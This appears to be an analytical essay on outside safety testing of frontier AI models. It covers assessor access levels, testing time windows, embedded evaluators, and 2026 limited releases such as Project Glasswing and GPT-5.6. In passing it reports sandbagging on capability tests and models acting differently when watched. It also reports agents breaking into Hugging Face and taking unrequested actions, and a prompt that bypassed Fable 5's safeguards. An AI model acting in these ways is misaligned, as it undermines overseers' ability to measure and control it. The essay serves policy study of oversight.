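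Developers can use the votes to train a model as well as to choose between versions. Arena's co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos told The Next Web (2026) that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply paid human judgements for post-training. Arena's visitors do similar work in exchange for free use of the models. Its rival Design Arena also sells labs private evaluations and preference data, and Sacra estimates that it reached $60 million in annualised revenue in July 2026.

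Arena now earns money from companies whose products it ranks. It promises to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method regardless of any commercial interest, and it has published the code that calculates its ratings. Outsiders can use that code to check the calculations, but only on the part of its data that Arena releases. Singh and colleagues found that the public datasets left out the private contests.

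## What outside safety assessors can see and change

Safety assessors may see much more of a model and the company that built it than visitors to Arena, who see only the model's answers. How much assessors can see determines how much their findings can prove. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time.

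### What assessors may receive

At a minimum, assessors send requests to the unreleased model and read its answers, as a customer would. This shows them how the product will probably behave, but not everything it can do. If the model doesn't explain how to break into a network, assessors may be unable to tell whether it lacks the ability or its training made it refuse.

OpenAI let assessors in cybersecurity and biology test GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows roughly what someone who bypassed them could do with the model, and comparing the two sets of results shows how much difference the safeguards make.

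Several other GPT-5 assessors could read the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer. A low score on a test of hacking skill is reassuring only if the model was trying. A trace may show that the model recognised the test and underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. But traces are not a complete record of how a model reaches its answers, so a trace with no sign of sandbagging does not rule it out.

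Assessors can also use the developer's internal results to check their own work. If the developer's staff got a much higher score from the model on the same skill, the assessors probably tested it badly. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. The results themselves would have been more useful, because METR could then have judged how well OpenAI had tested.

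Some assessors can also question a lab's staff. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company shared unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. Interviews can reveal problems that an outsider would not have known to ask about.

Labs do not give outside assessors equal access. In a 2026 forum discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, one participant noted that METR had publicly confirmed testing GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards before release. Another said Apollo Research had no version of Anthropic's Claude Fable without the model's strict filters on AI research. A METR employee wrote that always working under those filters would be "pretty bad" for measuring a model's skill at AI research, since they block some of the work an assessor needs to test.

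### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues group the possibilities into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Requests and answers, including from checkpoints and versions without safeguards; reasoning traces | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, how the safeguards work, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
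| AL2 | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, responses of the safety classifiers | Methods of the internal tests, detailed settings for tools and text generation | At least 20 business days | A more reliable upper estimate of ability, and how well safeguards survive targeted attacks |
| AL3 | Full view and control of the model's internal calculations | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Whether the model hides abilities, and whether the company's own safety results hold up |

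They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for large gains in ability, and AL3 for step changes or when the release decision depends on the assessment.

An assessor with AL1 access has to discover how often a model misbehaves by running it many times. Suppose a dangerous behaviour occurs in 1% of runs. The chance of seeing none in 300 runs is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. An assessor who sees no such behaviour in 300 runs can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. In general,

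highest rate still plausible ≈ 3 / number of clean runs

The assessor would need about 300,000 runs without the behaviour to rule out a rate of one in 100,000. At that rate, the behaviour would appear about ten times a day in a product that handles a million similar requests daily.

Word probabilities, which come with AL2, can shorten this work. Before a model produces each word or part of a word, it calculates a probability for every option. If the dangerous answer is a single word, an assessor can read its probability from one request, even if that probability is tiny. This helps less with long tasks, because a model can reach the same harmful result through countless sequences of words.

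Fine-tuning addresses another weakness of AL1, which is that ordinary requests may fail to bring out an ability the model has. Brief extra training on suitable examples can reveal it. This gives assessors a better estimate of what a determined attacker could get from the model, especially if customers can fine-tune it too.

With AL3, the assessor can examine the numbers inside the model as it works, and may find patterns associated with deception even when the answers look innocent. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside assessors had not yet piloted this on closed models, which the public cannot download. They considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

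### How long assessors get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists the time windows that developers and assessors have disclosed, quoting a system card or an assessor's report for most of them. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could contain errors.

| Model and launch | Assessor | Disclosed window |
|---|---|---|
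| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about seven months before launch; length of access not stated |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing, starting four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before launch |
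| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Many assessments have no disclosed access window, so those in the table may not be typical. The table also tends to make developers look better, because an assessor with seven days of access may not have been able to test on all seven. Of the windows with a stated length, only METR's access to GPT-5 reached the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues require even for AL1, and METR spent three of those four weeks testing.

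Assessors with three weeks or less can usually run tests they already have, but they rarely have time to design new ones, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed. This can make a model look safer than it is. If it scores zero because the assessor's software could not operate its tools properly, the score does not measure its ability.

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another on January 26. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo's decision was more informative than a hurried verdict would have been, but the release also shows that a launch can go ahead without a formal assessment from an outside assessor.

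Findings about an early checkpoint may also not hold for the released model. When the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4, it said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities (quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*).

More time does not fully solve this. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change considerably during a 20-day assessment, so the version tested may differ too much from the one released. A sensible compromise would be for assessors to test early checkpoints at length, then briefly retest the release candidate, with the developer explaining what had changed. SecureBio partly did this by testing two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, but it had only eight days for both.

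### What assessors have changed

The best-documented case is the review of OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss, its downloadable model. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology or hacking on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities. Few organisations outside the major labs could run the large training experiments this required, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked assessors to check its methods and results.

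Over several weeks, the company shared details of its fine-tuning and records of the model's test runs, and collected structured recommendations, which led it to change the procedure. The case is so well documented because the company published a list of the recommendations it adopted and rejected.

The outside assessors of gpt-oss reviewed experiments that OpenAI had designed and run. They could point out gaps in the evidence but could not find out for themselves how dangerous the model might become. OpenAI does not claim that their advice changed its decision to release the model.

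Government institutes have prompted more direct fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two institutes as voluntary. CAISI found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The UK institute had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse weekly since May 2025, using tools that the public does not have.

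These cases identify an outsider, a specific kind of fault and a repair, all of which are missing from the accounts of early customers. They also suggest that a developer can act quickly on a security hole, because it has a clear location and staff can close it without retraining the model. A tendency to deceive may come from the training itself, and if an assessor discovers it a week before launch, the developer has few choices besides delay.

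None of these cases shows an assessor stopping or delaying a release.

### When governments control access

The UK institute had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). But its access depended on American companies and, as became clear in September 2026, on the American government. That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK testers access to new models until its own officials had examined them, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

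On October 12, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He said the UK had worked closely with the US to secure it and that he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

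The hold was brief but still had a downside. The UK institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and its testers have caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for. If US officials always went first, the institute would have even less time to test before launch, when it already had as few as three working days.

American officials have extended their own testing. Stan reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews in the US, which CAISI conducts. A later executive order and governments' role in choosing a model's first users fall under the subject of limited releases.

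### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets more definite expectations for the companies that sign it. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside assessors, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but other interpretations are possible.

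Some of its provisions are more specific:

- At least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods.
- Where relevant to the risk and the method, the assessment team should receive the model's behaviour document, system prompt, training data and past test results.
- Assessors should examine how well safeguards work, including under attack.
- For monitoring after release, outside assessors should get the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning traces.

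Seven months after the Code appeared, the UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which looks very short under the first of these provisions. This does not by itself prove a breach, since the Code's wording is "most" rather than "all", and a company may rely on other assessments.

The United States has relied more on promises. In late September 2026, President Trump and the leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that encourages each company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

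### Assessors inside the company

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Apollo gives two more reasons for placing assessors inside the company. Many risks depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which assessors cannot learn by sending requests to a model. Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The 300-run calculation would then fail, because it assumes the model acts the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

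In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had begun work on these terms and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions.

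Accenture is the most questionable choice. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation directly and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is probably large enough not to depend on Anthropic. But an open letter from a group of evaluators calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the labs they assess, and Accenture would have trouble meeting that stricter standard.

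On November 16, OpenAI announced its own arrangements, which will involve four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting what happens inside them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four will do. Apollo Research and Transluce give more detail about their own work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

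| Assessor | Task | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated |
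| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Not stated |

OpenAI says assessors will see some of the resources its researchers use, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and see the reasoning traces and rewards from reinforcement learning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An assessor who sees the rewards can check whether training encourages a model to deceive, instead of guessing from how the finished model behaves.

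This is much more access than a few days with a release candidate, but less than most employees have. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

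Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It notes that OpenAI admitted METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's September promise. That seems right, since employees do not normally need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

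Two of Apollo's terms partly make up for these limits. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unflattering. It would be hard for Apollo to prove that OpenAI had broken this promise. However, Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so it can tell readers which questions it could not answer.

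Employees also need to feel safe to speak candidly with assessors. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Either way, employees who have heard the accusation may be less candid with future assessors.

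### Security, cost and the replies

Labs have serious reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list the security risks. Someone could steal the model or reconstruct its abilities from its outputs. An assessor might tamper with the model, learn how to defeat its safeguards or expose secrets by accident. Attackers could steal an assessor's password, and access might stay open after the work ends.

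Researchers have already worked out details of a model's size and design from word probabilities, one of the things AL2 provides. Attackers also target assessors. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and another in which they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

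The usual reply to security concerns is that assessors can study a model closely without holding a copy. Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving assessors temporary accounts with only the permissions they need, and recording what they do. The most sensitive documents can stay in a supervised room. Other industries already use such methods with auditors. A participant in the *Model access for third-parties* discussion adds that labs already trust many employees with this access, so giving it to a much smaller number of outsiders need not increase the risk by much.

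These replies are more convincing for some kinds of access than for others. Supervised on-site work addresses most of the risk of theft, but an assessor who visits several labs will still remember what they learned at each. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help. Security is also a weak reason to require approval before an assessor speaks to a particular employee on site, unless that employee works on something outside the assessment.

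The other objection is that setting up secure access takes time from staff who understand both the model and its protection, and they are usually busy just before a launch. Longer assessments may also delay the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate the work and adopt common standards, so that they do not have to negotiate every assessment from scratch. Embedded assessors might also reduce the pressure because they can start months before a launch, though they will take up employees' time throughout.

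Assessors' own capacity is limited. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but hiring experienced staff takes time. Its team at Anthropic has six members. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with the material. Krell sells security services and has no inside knowledge of the project, but an earlier investigation supports his point.

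After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

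Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Outsiders can partly judge access and resources from the published terms. They will learn much more about influence when an embedded assessor reports a serious fault in a model the company is about to release.

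## Limited releases and who decides on the first users

Early access usually ends within weeks, when the developer releases the model to everyone. In 2026, some developers stopped at a limited release to selected users, while everyone else waited, received a more restricted version, or got no access. Being selected was then worth much more than a chance to comment before launch.

OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI feared people would use it for disinformation, whereas the main worry in 2026 was hacking. The company released versions in stages and shared the model with chosen partners, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

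### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but it proved unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

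Anthropic said it wanted defenders to find and repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It named 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote.

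Many partners had already used the model for several weeks by then, so for them Glasswing began as ordinary early access, but no general release followed.

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, with power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies better represented than before. They joined about 50 original members, bringing the total to roughly 200. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* put it at more than 200 companies and governments. On June 1, the European Commission confirmed that it had reached its own agreement to access Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

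Anthropic chose these users itself. It explained that a successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. These criteria are sensible, but a rejected organisation could not use them to show that Anthropic had made a mistake. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders could not check its choices either. Axios found that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

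In return, Anthropic learned how the model performed on real software at large scale. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the hard part had become checking, reporting and repairing them. Anthropic therefore planned to shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them, and it offered trusted security teams the tools it had built for its partners. These steps changed its support programme but did not alter Mythos.

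Anthropic planned to launch its new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model and refine them there rather than on Mythos, which posed more risk. Ordinary Opus customers, not Glasswing's members, would therefore have discovered how often the safeguards blocked harmless work.

### A preview for the government

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that crossed a threshold on this test would be classed as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models.

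According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a developer under that framework could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and would work with the government to select those partners. The order turned early access for chosen defenders, which Glasswing had provided as one company's project, into federal policy.

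The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Earlier drafts had allowed the government 90 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry" in the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

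In several accounts, the government's 30 days run up to public release, but in Taft's summary they come before the release to trusted partners. If Taft is right, the public could wait through those 30 days and then through the partners' period of exclusive access. RUSI describes the arrangement as a "preview before the preview".

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

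Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, whether they were in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

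The cause turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much older Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the gap in the safeguards exposed no new danger. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted to make Fable 5 available again.

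Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it went offline, but Glasswing's foreign members were still waiting for Mythos 5.

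This is one of the best-documented cases of outsiders changing a 2026 product, because the finder, the fault, the fix and its side effect are all public. Anthropic changed a classifier and does not report retraining Fable 5. It is unclear whether Amazon's researchers found the technique during early access or after the release. Much of their influence came from the report reaching the government. Anthropic considered the finding borderline and would probably not have withdrawn its model over it.

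### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day the government approved Mythos 5's partial return. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve customers individually or limit the launch to about 20 of them.

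*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) helps explain why accounts of the selection differ. OpenAI said it shared names with the government, which gave feedback. OpenAI therefore made the list, but a customer needed the government's clearance to stay on it. Neither side published criteria, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) does not name the partners.

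When one of OpenAI's classifiers flags possible misuse, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, which delays some legitimate work and blocks some of it. OpenAI wanted to learn from the twenty vetted companies how often this happened to ordinary users, and promised to use the companies' feedback to reduce unnecessary interruptions before the wider release. The sample was narrow, because these companies could report that a safeguard had interrupted a routine software repair, but probably not how it affected students or hobbyists.

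The general release came on July 9, after a 13-day preview. The documented effect was on timing. OpenAI's plan to adjust its safeguards is plausible, but it is not evidence that any partner's report led to an adjustment.

### From chosen customers to restricted abilities

In September, OpenAI restricted both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they could do with it, reserving the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers. It had already used a similar system for GPT-5.5. Axios's article on "kingmakers" describes how OpenAI vetted security researchers and organisations, then gave those it accepted a version with fewer guardrails for finding bugs and studying malicious software.

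RUSI notes that some researchers in such programmes do not fully understand what access they have received, which limits what they can report.

Anthropic made a similar change on October 6, when it opened a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access. Security teams can apply, and Anthropic said Glasswing's members would move into one of the tiers. By late November, Anthropic's newest restricted model was Mythos 5.2, which is available to vetted security teams and life scientists. The public can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards.

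The restriction appears to affect most users little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted version scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and the public version 74.6%. The restriction affects anyone who needs the blocked abilities much more. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a hacking test, and Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5.2.

The price has also fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. But by default, Anthropic stores what customers send to Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, though some verified security customers can keep an existing exemption. It imposed the same rule on Fable 5 to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and admitted that this harmed its relations with customers.

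| Limited release | Who chose the users | Published basis | What the developer received | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Damage an attack on the member could cause; security requirements from June | Experience of finding and fixing flaws at scale; later, fees | More members and more help with repairs |
| Mythos 5, restored June 26 | The government approved a set of US organisations | None | Permission to resume part of its service | Timing |
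| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI proposed names and the government cleared them | None | Feedback on how safeguards affected normal work | Timing |
| GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions, September | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Fewer functions for other customers |

None of these cases includes a documented change to the trained model. That may be because a developer chooses a limited release when it believes the model is already too capable for general use. The remaining question is how to control the model, and a partner's report is most useful for answering that.

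### The framework stays secret

The administration finished the order's voluntary framework by August 3 and invited companies to the White House the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official who confirmed this gave no details. The White House had still not published the text as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

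The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know: which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That last question had already come up in September, when the White House briefly held up British testing of new models. Without the text, outsiders cannot judge whether a developer followed the framework or whether officials treated developers alike.

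The September accord between the White House and six AI companies contains commitments on internal controls, an internal team to maintain them, outside audits and board oversight, but none on who gets a model first. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets it as a turn towards lighter regulation, which the president called "self-policing". Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is favourable to the accord but objects that companies still do not know when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

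Meanwhile, the public is learning less from the government's own testers. The Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that CAISI, under its new name, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress its findings. This would be hard to notice now that the centre doesn't publish them.

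### The case for a head start

The argument for Glasswing is that attackers will eventually have models as capable as Mythos, so defenders should start looking for flaws in their own software first. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards.

Giving a few organisations early access can also protect many others. When maintainers fix flaws in a widely used program, a hospital that uses it is safer after its next update, even if the hospital isn't part of Glasswing. This is the best reason to favour large software suppliers.

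The early results support the first half of this argument well. More than 10,000 serious flaws were found in about eight weeks, or roughly 200 for each original partner. There is weaker support for the second half, that owners will repair the flaws in time. Finding a flaw does not make it less dangerous, and Anthropic describes checking and repair as the bottleneck. The value of the head start depends on how many repairs reach users before attackers catch up. That figure would be much more useful to the public than the number of flaws found.

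Another problem is that Glasswing was small compared with the likely need. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members made up one in a thousand of them.

The argument fits GPT-5.6 less well. Thirteen days is very little time to find flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes, and OpenAI did not present its 20 partners as defenders. It said the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, and complained that the restriction kept the tool from "cyber defenders" among others. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying this. Still, the preview makes more sense as extra time for testing than as a head start for defenders.

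### Competitors, small organisations and foreigners

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of Glasswing's first partners, sell security products. A competitor without Mythos has to protect its customers with a weaker model and may struggle to explain this to them. Under a limited release, the competitor may have to wait months for access, or until the developer decides to grant it.

Axios reported that security companies were scrambling to get the new models into their products, but left open whether those with access would build anything that others could not match. An advantage from early access is therefore plausible but unproven. Developers also benefit, because they can sell a powerful model while telling the public that it is in safe hands, and they gain a new kind of influence over the companies that depend on them.

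Amazon, Google and Microsoft were founding partners of Glasswing and also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They run much of the world's computing and would belong on any list of critical software suppliers, though their commercial ties to Anthropic could suggest favouritism. Anthropic's reasons for choosing the partners whose names are secret are easier to question.

Anthropic has made access easier for some smaller organisations by letting maintainers of open-source software apply from the start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help these maintainers. The move from invitations to applications should also help organisations with no contacts at the company, but they will still need staff who can pass the vetting, run the model and deal with a few hundred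 newly discovered flaws.

Foreign organisations can meet every requirement and still lose access. All 11 of Glasswing's named founding partners are American. The June expansion brought in members from more than 15 countries, but the Commerce directive shut them out ten days later. American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. RUSI argues that allied countries learned from the episode that Washington could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight.

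RUSI expects some of those countries to respond by building their own models and others to rely on open-weight ones. It doubts that many can become fully independent, but Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. No American agency can switch off a model that is already running on someone else's computers. If enough foreign customers choose such models, restrictions intended to preserve American control over advanced AI will weaken that control.

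### When the government picks the customers

OpenAI accepted the government's conditions for GPT-5.6 as a short-term step, but Sam Altman disliked the idea of the government picking the customers. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that officials were turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, called the licensing "informal" and complained that it had no consistent rules. If officials leave a company off a list, it has no published standard to cite and nowhere to appeal.

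When a developer chooses the first users, it can also leave organisations out without explaining why, as Anthropic could with Glasswing. A customer rejected by one developer can try another, whereas a government can apply the same refusal to all of them. But being able to try another developer helps less while only one or two companies have the kind of model the customer needs.

RUSI objects that a classified threshold determines which models qualify under the American order, but it does not object to governments seeing models early. It points to the European Union, where the AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which are public. Anthropic similarly believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said the June directive met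 none of those conditions.

It is also doubtful that these arrangements are fully voluntary. OpenAI agreed to its preview two weeks after the government had shown, with Fable 5, that it could take a model off the market in an afternoon. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which Bove suggests gave it good reason to improve relations with the government. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. It had resisted earlier requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites.

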